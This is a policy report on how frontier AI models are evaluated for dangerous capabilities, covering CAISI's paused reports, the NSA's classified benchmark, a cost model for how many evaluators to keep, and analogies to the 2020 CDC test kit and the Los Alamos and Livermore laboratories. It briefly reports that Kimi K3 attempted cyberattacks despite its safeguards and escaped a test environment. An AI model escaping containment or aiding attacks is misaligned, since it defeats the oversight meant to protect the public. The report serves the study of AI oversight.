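An evaluator's best tests may have to be secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the new arrangement but explains the reason for classifying the benchmark. Adversaries who could study it might work out which attacks the government can detect.

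The pause in CAISI's reports reportedly came as officials grew more worried that models such as Claude Mythos Preview could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Attackers can use published scores to choose a model. But concern about misuse does not fit well with the reports CAISI kept publishing. In July it published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose developers had released their weights or were about to. Results for downloadable models are the most likely to help attackers. CAISI even reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Concern about misuse may still explain some of the silence about American models, but commercial and diplomatic motives could also explain the pattern. The pause may also have applied only to certain reports.

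The Associated Press reports that some people argued the move towards the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was a reason to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This is plausible, because good tests achieve little if the people in charge never hear about them. By November, though, the centre's annual budget had not changed.

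In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, several specialists at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, welcomed the order and treated the classified benchmark as a step towards a more systematic approach. But one of them, Theo Bearman, pointed out that the benchmarking process had no apparent role for outside evaluators and that government staff alone might not keep up with new models. He also wanted the definition of a covered model to include biological and other weapons and the automation of AI research. As written, the definition would exclude a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking.

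### Who checks the NSA's decision?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch it. The NSA develops the benchmark with the Treasury and CISA, but the same small group of agencies writes the test and sees the results, and one official makes the final decision.

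Developers cannot easily challenge that decision either. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports. A company might not learn how its model scored, since under the order the agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". For now the label has limited consequences because the rest of the programme is voluntary. It would matter much more if a later law restricted covered models.

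The Federation proposes that outside assessors work between the developers and the agencies. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts and don't rely on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order doesn't include any.

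Such assessors could find technical mistakes in a classified benchmark without making it public, which is an improvement. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so an assessor that depended on that department's contracts might hesitate to embarrass it. The proposal would therefore protect better against honest error than against political pressure. It would also do little for outside readers unless the assessors could publish at least a summary.

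The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, raises further practical problems. Developers may decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and federal systems become an attractive target for attackers if they hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

### What people could still read after June

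UK AISI and METR both kept publishing during the pause in CAISI's reports. UK AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra in September, and METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk estimates in October and of its research automation in November. Transformer found several weaknesses credited to UK AISI in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies kept private. But readers of those documents were already relying on UK AISI, so they lost little when CAISI's reports paused.

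The two governments' work on cyberattacks overlapped directly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which their institutes published on 23 July, reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. UK AISI owns the simulated network and could probably have run The Last Ones alone.

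It is harder to say who would have filled the gap in biology. CAISI (2026) reported on 17 July that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. This measures how often a model refuses, not how much it could help someone make a weapon. The work discussed above that UK AISI and METR published after June was mostly about cyberattacks, automated research and misaligned models. SecureBio works on biological risk, but developers decide how long it gets with their unreleased models.

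CAISI specialised in public comparisons between Chinese and American models, which carried the authority of the US government. In the spring, for instance, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Budd valued these reports because they warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

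CAISI also tested whether Chinese models repeated government propaganda or censored their answers. Under the administration's own AI plan, it was supposed to publish such findings where appropriate. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that these findings were missing from its latest evaluations. Propaganda is not a dangerous capability in the sense used here, but the omission shows how one subject can drop out of reports that otherwise continue, and a reader who saw only the Kimi K3 assessment might never have noticed it.

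The models that CAISI still wrote about were also the easiest for others to test. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open model. Khanna cites a private researcher who found in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. Unreleased American models are much harder for outsiders to test, because the developer has to give permission. Even before June, the public had no right to see test results for those models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

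The Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too broad. NIST has since invited comments on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring uplift (how much AI improves what people can do) until 22 February 2027. Other evaluators can use that guidance, but it will not show whether a particular model is dangerous.

### When testing continues in secret

Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. If so, much less was lost than if testing had stopped. The table compares the two cases.

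| Who uses the results | If testing stops | If testing continues in secret |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Learns nothing from the evaluator | Can fix problems, if the evaluator shares them |
| Officials | Must rely on the developer or another evaluator | Can act on the results |
| Other evaluators | Cannot compare findings or learn from mistakes | The same, unless they have access |
| Customers, network defenders and most legislators | Get no warning | Get no warning, and may wrongly assume that all is well |

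Secret testing can still prevent harm. If CAISI finds that a model will help with an attack and the developer fixes the safeguard before release, the public is safer even if it never hears about the test.

This works only if someone with power pays attention. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department blocked access to them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. When officials ignore an evaluator that can publish its findings, journalists, customers and Congress can ask why, but CAISI had largely lost the ability to publish.

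Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a working evaluator from a failing one. Suppose CAISI lost half its cyber specialists next month and cut its tests from several weeks to two days. Its public output might look the same. Outsiders would have to wait for a leak, and leakers may have their own reasons for making things look better or worse.

To solve part of this problem without releasing test questions, the government could publish a list of the models it had tested, with the dates, types of risk and number of staff involved, and give Congress a fuller account in private. Hickok criticises the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Even the list alone would show whether testing had stopped, but not whether the tests were any good, so a second body with access to the classified results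 would still be useful.

### The faulty COVID-19 test of February 2020

A central tester failed much more clearly in the US at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. American laboratories depended on a single test kit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the kit on 4 February 2020, and the CDC began sending it to public health laboratories within the next two days. By about 8 February, some laboratories were reporting positive reactions in samples that contained no virus. The CDC announced the problem on 12 February.

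The kit had three components for detecting the virus, and two were faulty. CDC scientists explained in the journal *PLOS ONE* (2021) that synthetic genetic material had contaminated one, while parts of the other reacted with each other. In a 2023 review, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services pointed to weaknesses in how the CDC developed the kit and in its wider laboratory quality control.

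On 26 February, about 18 days after the first reports of trouble, federal officials let laboratories use the kit without its third component. Until then, most public health laboratories had to send samples to the CDC and wait for the results.

Other laboratories could have helped sooner. Researchers in Berlin had published a working test in January, and some American hospitals and universities were able to make their own. But under the emergency rules that applied from 4 February, a laboratory needed the FDA's authorisation before it could use its own test on patients. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February, 25 days after it authorised the CDC's kit. The CDC's mistake did so much damage because the rules kept capable laboratories from filling the gap.

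It is hard to say how many infections these weeks caused. Testing was also limited in March, when laboratories had working kits but too few supplies, so a perfect kit would not have prevented every shortage.

The 2020 case is only partly comparable to AI, because no American rule stops METR or UK AISI from testing a model if the developer agrees. A compulsory licence for evaluators could create such a barrier, and the 2020 case is a good reason for any licensing law to include an emergency exception. A barrier already exists for the NSA's classified benchmark, which nobody without a security clearance can run.

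The COVID-19 kit's failure was also easy to detect. Every laboratory ran the kit on a sample without the virus, and a positive reaction showed at once that something was wrong. An AI evaluator has no equally simple way to discover that a test is missing dangerous abilities. The kit failed by accident, whereas officials apparently chose to restrict CAISI's reports and could reverse that choice in a day. Infections multiplied with each week of delay, but a few weeks without a public report on an AI model may do no harm if the model turns out to be safe.

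### How long a gap lasts

The harm from losing an evaluator grows with the number of models released before someone replaces it. Replacement takes as long as outsiders need to notice the loss, plus the time a substitute needs to start work.

Suppose developers release two frontier models a month and one in ten is dangerous. Suppose also that outsiders take a month to notice that an evaluator has failed, and that a replacement needs three more months to hire staff and negotiate access. Eight models come out in those four months, of which 0.8 are dangerous on average. With the error rates from the start of this section, losing the only evaluator means that about 0.65 more dangerous models are missed. If a second evaluator was already testing the same models, the figure is about 0.065.

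Now suppose the only evaluator worked in secret and nobody noticed its failure for a year. The gap would last 15 months and cover 30 models, and the number of additional missed dangers would rise to about 2.4. With these figures, which are invented but not absurd, slow detection does more damage than slow replacement.

In the CAISI case, journalists noticed the change within about a week of the executive order, and UK AISI was already a partial substitute for evaluating cyberattack capabilities because it had its own staff, tests and access to models. A private evaluator starting from nothing would need far longer, because it would have to persuade developers to give it access. Its staff would also need clearances for any classified work, and O'Brien warns that bureaucracy makes these slow to get. Even UK AISI depends on American companies for access to their unreleased models and on its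 own government for permission to publish.

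## How many evaluators should there be, and for which risks?

A second evaluator limits the damage when the first one fails, but it also gives dangerous test material one more place to leak from. We can weigh these effects, at least roughly, by combining the formulas for missed dangers and for leaks.

### Weighing missed dangers against leaks

Let M be the harm done if every evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and H the harm done if the test material leaks, in the same units. If n evaluators all hold the material, then

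expected loss = M × [c + (1−c)aⁿ] + H × [1 − (1−q)ⁿ]

As before, c is the chance of an error that misleads every evaluator, a is the chance that any one evaluator makes its own mistake, and q is the chance that any one evaluator leaks the material in a given year. Suppose developers release one dangerous model a year, c and a are both 10%, q is 2%, and M is 100.

With two evaluators, the chance that both miss the danger is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 10.9%, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If H is also 100, the expected loss is 10.9 + 3.96, or about 14.9. The table shows this calculation for other values, with the lowest loss in each of the last three columns in bold.

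| Evaluators | Chance that all miss | Chance of a leak | Loss if H = 10 | Loss if H = 100 | Loss if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 2% | 19.2 | 21.0 | **39.0** |
| 2 | 10.9% | 3.96% | 11.3 | **14.9** | 50.5 |
| 3 | 10.09% | 5.88% | **10.7** | 16.0 | 68.9 |
| 4 | 10.01% | 7.76% | 10.8 | 17.8 | 87.6 |

The best number of evaluators is therefore three if a leak would do a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, two if the two would do equal harm, and one if a leak would do ten times as much.

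The best number of evaluators depends only on the ratio of H to M. A second evaluator is worth adding if H is less than about 4 times M, a third if it is less than about 0.4 times M, and a fourth if it is less than about 0.04 times M. Because the leak must be about ten times less harmful, relative to M, to justify each further evaluator, an estimate of the ratio that is off by a factor of two or three will often still give the right number.

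The result depends more on how good the evaluators are. If each evaluator's own error rate is 30% instead of 10%, the best numbers become five, three and (only just) one. If better security cuts q from 2% to 0.2%, the best number rises from one to two when H is 1,000. Halving c doesn't change the best number when H is 100, but it lowers the expected loss with two evaluators from 14.9 to 9.9, which is more than any change in the number of evaluators could.

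The calculation also assumes that every team that checks a model keeps its own copy of the dangerous file. A second team could instead read the file in the first team's secure room, or use a less sensitive test of the same ability. Either way, it would reduce the chance of a miss while adding much less than 2% to the chance of a leak.

### What the calculation leaves out

Evaluators can lose their budgets or their permission to publish, which is a reason to have more of them. If each has a 10% chance of being unable to work when a dangerous model arrives, the effect is the same as raising *a* from 10% to 19%, and the best number of evaluators when *H* is 100 rises from two to three.

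Cost is a reason to have fewer evaluators. When H is 10, the third evaluator lowers the expected loss by only 0.6. If 100 units represent a $1 billion catastrophe, that reduction is worth about $6 million a year, which is less than METR spent in 2024. For a $10 billion catastrophe, it would be worth about $60 million a year, and the third evaluator would seem well worth its cost.

False alarms are another reason to have fewer evaluators, though a weaker one if a single alarm only leads to more testing. A further reason is that an evaluator might wrongly decide to publish the material, a risk the leak formula leaves out.

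The risk of capture can favor either fewer evaluators or more. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, having more of them gives developers more chances to find a lenient one. If someone else assigns the evaluators and all of them must publish their results, having more is safer, because a developer that wants to hide something has to win over every one.

### What governments do in other dangerous industries

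Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes. Eight were American, including those for aviation safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms. For each one, they recorded who designed the audits, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

Public bodies did more of the work where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to verify. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in collecting evidence, judging it and checking the auditors. For radio devices, private auditors do the first two jobs and the public body does only the third. There are so many different radio devices that a government agency would struggle to test them all.

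Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in AI tests that concern severe risks and need deep access or sensitive information. Private auditors, under public oversight, would handle standard benchmarks and most audits of a company's management and security.

The comparison describes what governments do but, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't measure whether any of these regimes prevents accidents. They assume that a regime works well when the auditors' strengths suit the industry's conditions. If a government agency did most of the auditing in a dangerous industry and did it badly, the comparison would not show this. Politics and history also shaped each regime.

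Some of the measurements are rough too. Stein and colleagues estimated how uncertain an industry's risks are partly from the length of its international standards, and how much the public cares from the number of Google News results. They averaged all their factors into a score from 1 to 3. Finance scored 1.5, aviation 2.43, nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, and advanced AI somewhere between 1.7 and 2.86. AI might therefore need only slightly more government involvement than finance, or more than nuclear cybersecurity.

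A government with a strong role in evaluations could still use one agency or several. Its role could also be temporary. In aviation, medical products and other fields, public bodies learned enough from their access to write standard procedures, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. A government that reserves AI tests for itself today could plan a similar handover.

### Who is able to write each test?

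In January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues proposed criteria for deciding who should develop a given test, though they note that developing a test and running it often overlap. Four criteria concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the sensitivity of the information, how urgently a test is needed, and whether the people writing the test have good reason to prevent the harm. Four concern the method: the access it needs to the model, its cost, the technical skill it requires, and how easily others can verify that it works. The researchers mention nine criteria in their abstract but number only eight. Independence from the developer, which they discuss separately, may be the ninth.

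In their procedure, a government first rules out anyone who lacks the skills, clearance, access or money. It then asks which of the rest would be fastest and which are independent enough. A developer with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could quickly detect a bad test.

Thurnherr and colleagues worked through examples from biology and cyberattacks. The table applies their criteria to three kinds of test, two of which they did not cover, so the entries are this report's own rough judgements.

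| Criterion | Nuclear: does the model give secret details of weapon design? | Biology: does it help novices do laboratory work? | Autonomy: can it do AI research unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Weapons scientists, mostly in government laboratories | Biologists in many places | AI researchers, mostly at developers |
| Sensitivity | Very high | Mostly low | Low |
| Urgency | Moderate, since a government test exists | High | High |
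| Reason to prevent the harm | Strong in government | Weaker in companies, since others bear most of the harm | Weak at developers, which gain from automated research |
| Access to the model | Reduced-safeguard version | Reduced-safeguard version | Deep, including records of internal use |
| Cost | Moderate | High | High |
| Technical skill | Elicitation on classified computers | Running controlled trials | Building long tasks and automatic graders |
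| Can outsiders verify it? | No | Yes, if the method is public | Partly |

For the nuclear test, the first step rules out everyone except government bodies and their cleared contractors. Outsiders cannot verify the test, so the best available check is a second cleared team.

Many organisations could develop the biology test. For a similar study, Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to write tests that others can verify. They assumed such a study would be relatively cheap, but Active Site's laboratory trial later cost $1.9 million, so governments may be able to afford fewer groups than the researchers hoped. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep a test of detailed weapons instructions inside government, with deep access to the model.

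The criteria conflict for the autonomy test. Developers have the skill and the access but also the worst conflict of interest, while independent evaluators need access that only developers can give. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute negotiate access on behalf of outside evaluators. This seems to suit the autonomy test, since almost nothing about it is dangerous to share.

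The criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them to the same test and reach different answers. Thurnherr and colleagues did not intend the criteria as a detailed formula, and they don't say how many evaluators to choose. They do warn that a government institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The US government has kept some of its most dangerous secrets in two competing laboratories for more than 70 years. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. The government opened a second design laboratory in Livermore, California, in 1952. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the government wanted competition, a wider range of designs and less risk of groupthink. The physicist Edward Teller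 and others also thought that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb.

Livermore's first few designs failed when it tested them in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 it was succeeding. Livermore and Los Alamos held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, which helped make warheads small enough for submarine missiles. They reviewed each other's work less often, because a test explosion showed whether a design worked. In one famous review, Los Alamos showed that a Livermore concept for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb was not feasible.

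Review became much more important after the US stopped test explosions in 1992, because scientists now have to predict from computer simulations whether ageing weapons would still work. The two laboratories use different programs and physical models, including models of how plutonium behaves. Both trust a result more if they get similar answers, and if they disagree, they look for the reason and usually learn something about how to model the weapon.

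The National Academies describe a more formal process that the laboratories' directors and their government overseers began in 2008. A team at one laboratory uses its own models to assess the other's weapons and reports to the other laboratory's director. That director uses the findings in an annual letter on the state of the weapons. No funding depends on the result. Some current and former directors think the process works because neither side wins or loses.

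Officials have considered closing one of the two design programmes. AIP's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards* reports that in February 1995 a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, proposed moving weapons design from Livermore to Los Alamos. The task force accepted the need for independent review but thought there were other ways to get it. That September, President Clinton decided to keep both laboratories, along with Sandia, which makes the weapons' non-nuclear parts. AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995) quotes the energy secretary explaining that the Defense Department was uncomfortable without a review function separate from Los Alamos. A University of California panel had recommended keeping all three laboratories for about ten years because the science of judging weapons without exploding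 them was still immature. AI evaluation is similarly immature, which favours keeping some duplication for now.

Twenty years later, the committee that wrote the National Academies report judged review at the laboratories "healthy and robust" and recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent teams with different methods. It also found several weaknesses:

- Outside their major reviews, the two laboratories had no written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do about the findings.
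- Some observers worried that staff moves and shared computer programs were making the laboratories too alike.
- In a competition to design a replacement warhead, each team criticised the other's design in front of officials at an early stage. Both designs improved, but the resentment was still there in 2015.

Two competent rivals can still miss the same problem, and people from outside the pair sometimes saw what insiders had missed. A British reviewer found a mathematical error that in-house reviews of a Sandia safety system had not caught. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages until someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested a better approach, which both adopted.

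This evidence is limited because the Energy Department owns the laboratories and paid for the study, and because nobody knows how many faults a single laboratory would have missed. Keeping secrets in several places may also have made them less secure. In 1999 a government panel reviewed two decades of security and counterintelligence problems at the department's laboratories, though a single laboratory might have had the same problems. Both laboratories also answer to the same department, so their rivalry protects against technical mistakes better than against political pressure.

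This history is most useful for tests of whether AI could help someone build nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore already hold nuclear weapons secrets, so giving both labs access to a test would add far less risk of a leak than the 2% assumed in the calculation. One lab could write the test and the other could review it.

### Arrangements between one evaluator and many

**Two independent evaluators for each severe risk** would protect against a missed danger and the loss of an evaluator. This would also be expensive, doubling the earlier estimate of 240 people for four threats at five developers. The weapons laboratories tried full duplication in 1996 and 1997, when two teams separately reassessed a single warhead, the W76. They later switched to smaller reviews, which people considered less cumbersome.

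AI evaluators could make a similar compromise, with the second team rerunning a few important tests and questioning the rest. A proposal in Tech Policy Press includes the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. This is cheaper still if both people work for the same evaluator, but they then share tests, managers and funding. The second person would catch slips but would do little to catch errors that come from what they share.

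**A third party could choose each evaluator from an accredited pool.** This is meant to keep developers from shopping for a favorable evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from developers that opt in and assign an accredited auditor to each audit. In Gujarat, a similar system with added checks made auditors much more honest.

Suppose one of four accredited evaluators is lenient. A developer that can choose will pick it every time, but random assignment gives the developer only a one-in-four chance of getting it. If the clearinghouse assigns two evaluators to each model, at least one of them will be strict. But conflicts of interest and the need for specialists could shrink the pool from four to one or two, leaving the clearinghouse little or no choice. Random assignment therefore depends on having more accredited organisations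 than any single model needs.

A developer that disliked the system could also decline to opt in unless the law or its customers required it. The clearinghouse might also be vulnerable to political pressure. The proposal leaves testing to private auditors on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, but a federal body that assigns those auditors would face the same problem.

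**Private testing with public judgement.** Under this arrangement, private evaluators collect the evidence and a public body decides what it means. This requires fewer scarce government staff and stops an evaluator from softening the verdict to please a client. Governments have already tried a different division of the work. Scale's *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, could create tests for Scale to run.

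The weakness is that a public judge sees only what the private evaluator found. If the evaluator did too little to draw out the model's capabilities, the file will show a low score and perhaps no sign that the testing was inadequate. The judge would need the power to order more tests, and some staff who can run them. A single public judge could also make the same mistake for every developer, or face political pressure to clear a favoured company. Publishing the reasons for each decision, with dangerous details removed, would make repeated mistakes and political pressure easier to notice.

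**Federally funded research centres** could assess models, so that the people who measure a model are separate from the NSA's director, who would still decide its status under the June executive order. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out how such a centre would work. The centre would test a model on secure computers, keep full records, and report for each standard that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined.

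The "undetermined" option is useful because evaluators with weak evidence should not have to call a model safe or dangerous. The written record would also make it harder for the director to ignore a finding without explanation. But if only one centre tested each model, no other centre would check its measurements. The Federation estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or several times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Two centres testing the same models would cost more, though they could share some facilities.

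The centres in this plan and the NSA both work for the Defense Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff. A centre at Commerce would be a more independent check on the NSA, although both departments answer to the president.

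**An auditor of auditors** protects the public from evaluators that are careless or too friendly to developers. American accounting offers a model. Accounting firms used to review one another's work under a supervisory board that the Securities and Exchange Commission came to regard as ineffective. After Enron and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. Accounting's experience with peer review is a warning for AI evaluators, who currently complete their own checklists.

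Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could fine evaluators or withdraw their accreditation. It could also pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit. One way it would inspect audits is by having a second auditor repeat them with the same access. According to *financial assurance*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, people who sent the agency comments suggested similar boards that would also train auditors and rule on conflicts of interest.

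Repeating audits deters leniency only if it happens often enough. Suppose a lenient report earns an evaluator $1 million, and the oversight body repeats one audit in ten and detects leniency half the time. The evaluator then has a 5% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed $20 million, more than twice what METR spent in 2024. If the body repeats half of all audits, a penalty of just over $4 million is enough. With three audits a year at each of six developers, the body would repeat nine audits a year, at a cost of at least $9 million.

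An oversight body can catch an evaluator who breaks the rules, but if the rules prescribe a bad test, the body may make every evaluator use that test. Its inspectors should therefore be able to report that an evaluator followed the standard and still missed something important.

### A number for each risk

The table gives rough numbers of evaluators for each type of risk. It counts the organisations that hold the most dangerous material separately from those that test the same model, because the first group can be much smaller.

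| Risk | Holders of the most dangerous material | Teams testing the same model | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One or two, all with the secrets already | Two, both cleared | One government laboratory writes the tests and another reviews them |
| Biology and chemistry | One or two | Two or three, mostly with less sensitive tests | Government handles detailed protocols; an accredited pool does the rest |
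| Cyberattacks | One or two for unrepaired flaws and secret methods | Two or three | Government and private teams with separate simulated networks |
| Deception and automated AI research | Hardly any such material exists | Three or more, with different methods | A third party assigns evaluators, who get deep access |

Biology is the hardest case because nobody can estimate the ratio of H to M with much confidence. Two organisations should hold a protocol if leaking it would do about as much harm as missing a dangerous model, but only one should if the leak would do five times as much. A model may be able to help thousands of people with many different pathogens, whereas a protocol covers a single pathogen, so the ratio is probably below one for many protocols. It could be far higher for a method of making a pathogen spread much more easily.

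For deception and automated AI research, the number of evaluators is limited by staff, developers' time and false alarms. A third team would add little by repeating the first two teams' methods, so it should use a different one, such as examining the model's internal activity while the others test its behaviour.

On these numbers, biology may have the most urgent need for another strong evaluator. SecureBio does much of the specialised private work there, helps the US and the EU develop their tests, and had only eight days with GPT-5.5. A second biology team with its own methods and several weeks of access would probably reduce the risk of missing a danger more than another team running the same kind of cyber test.
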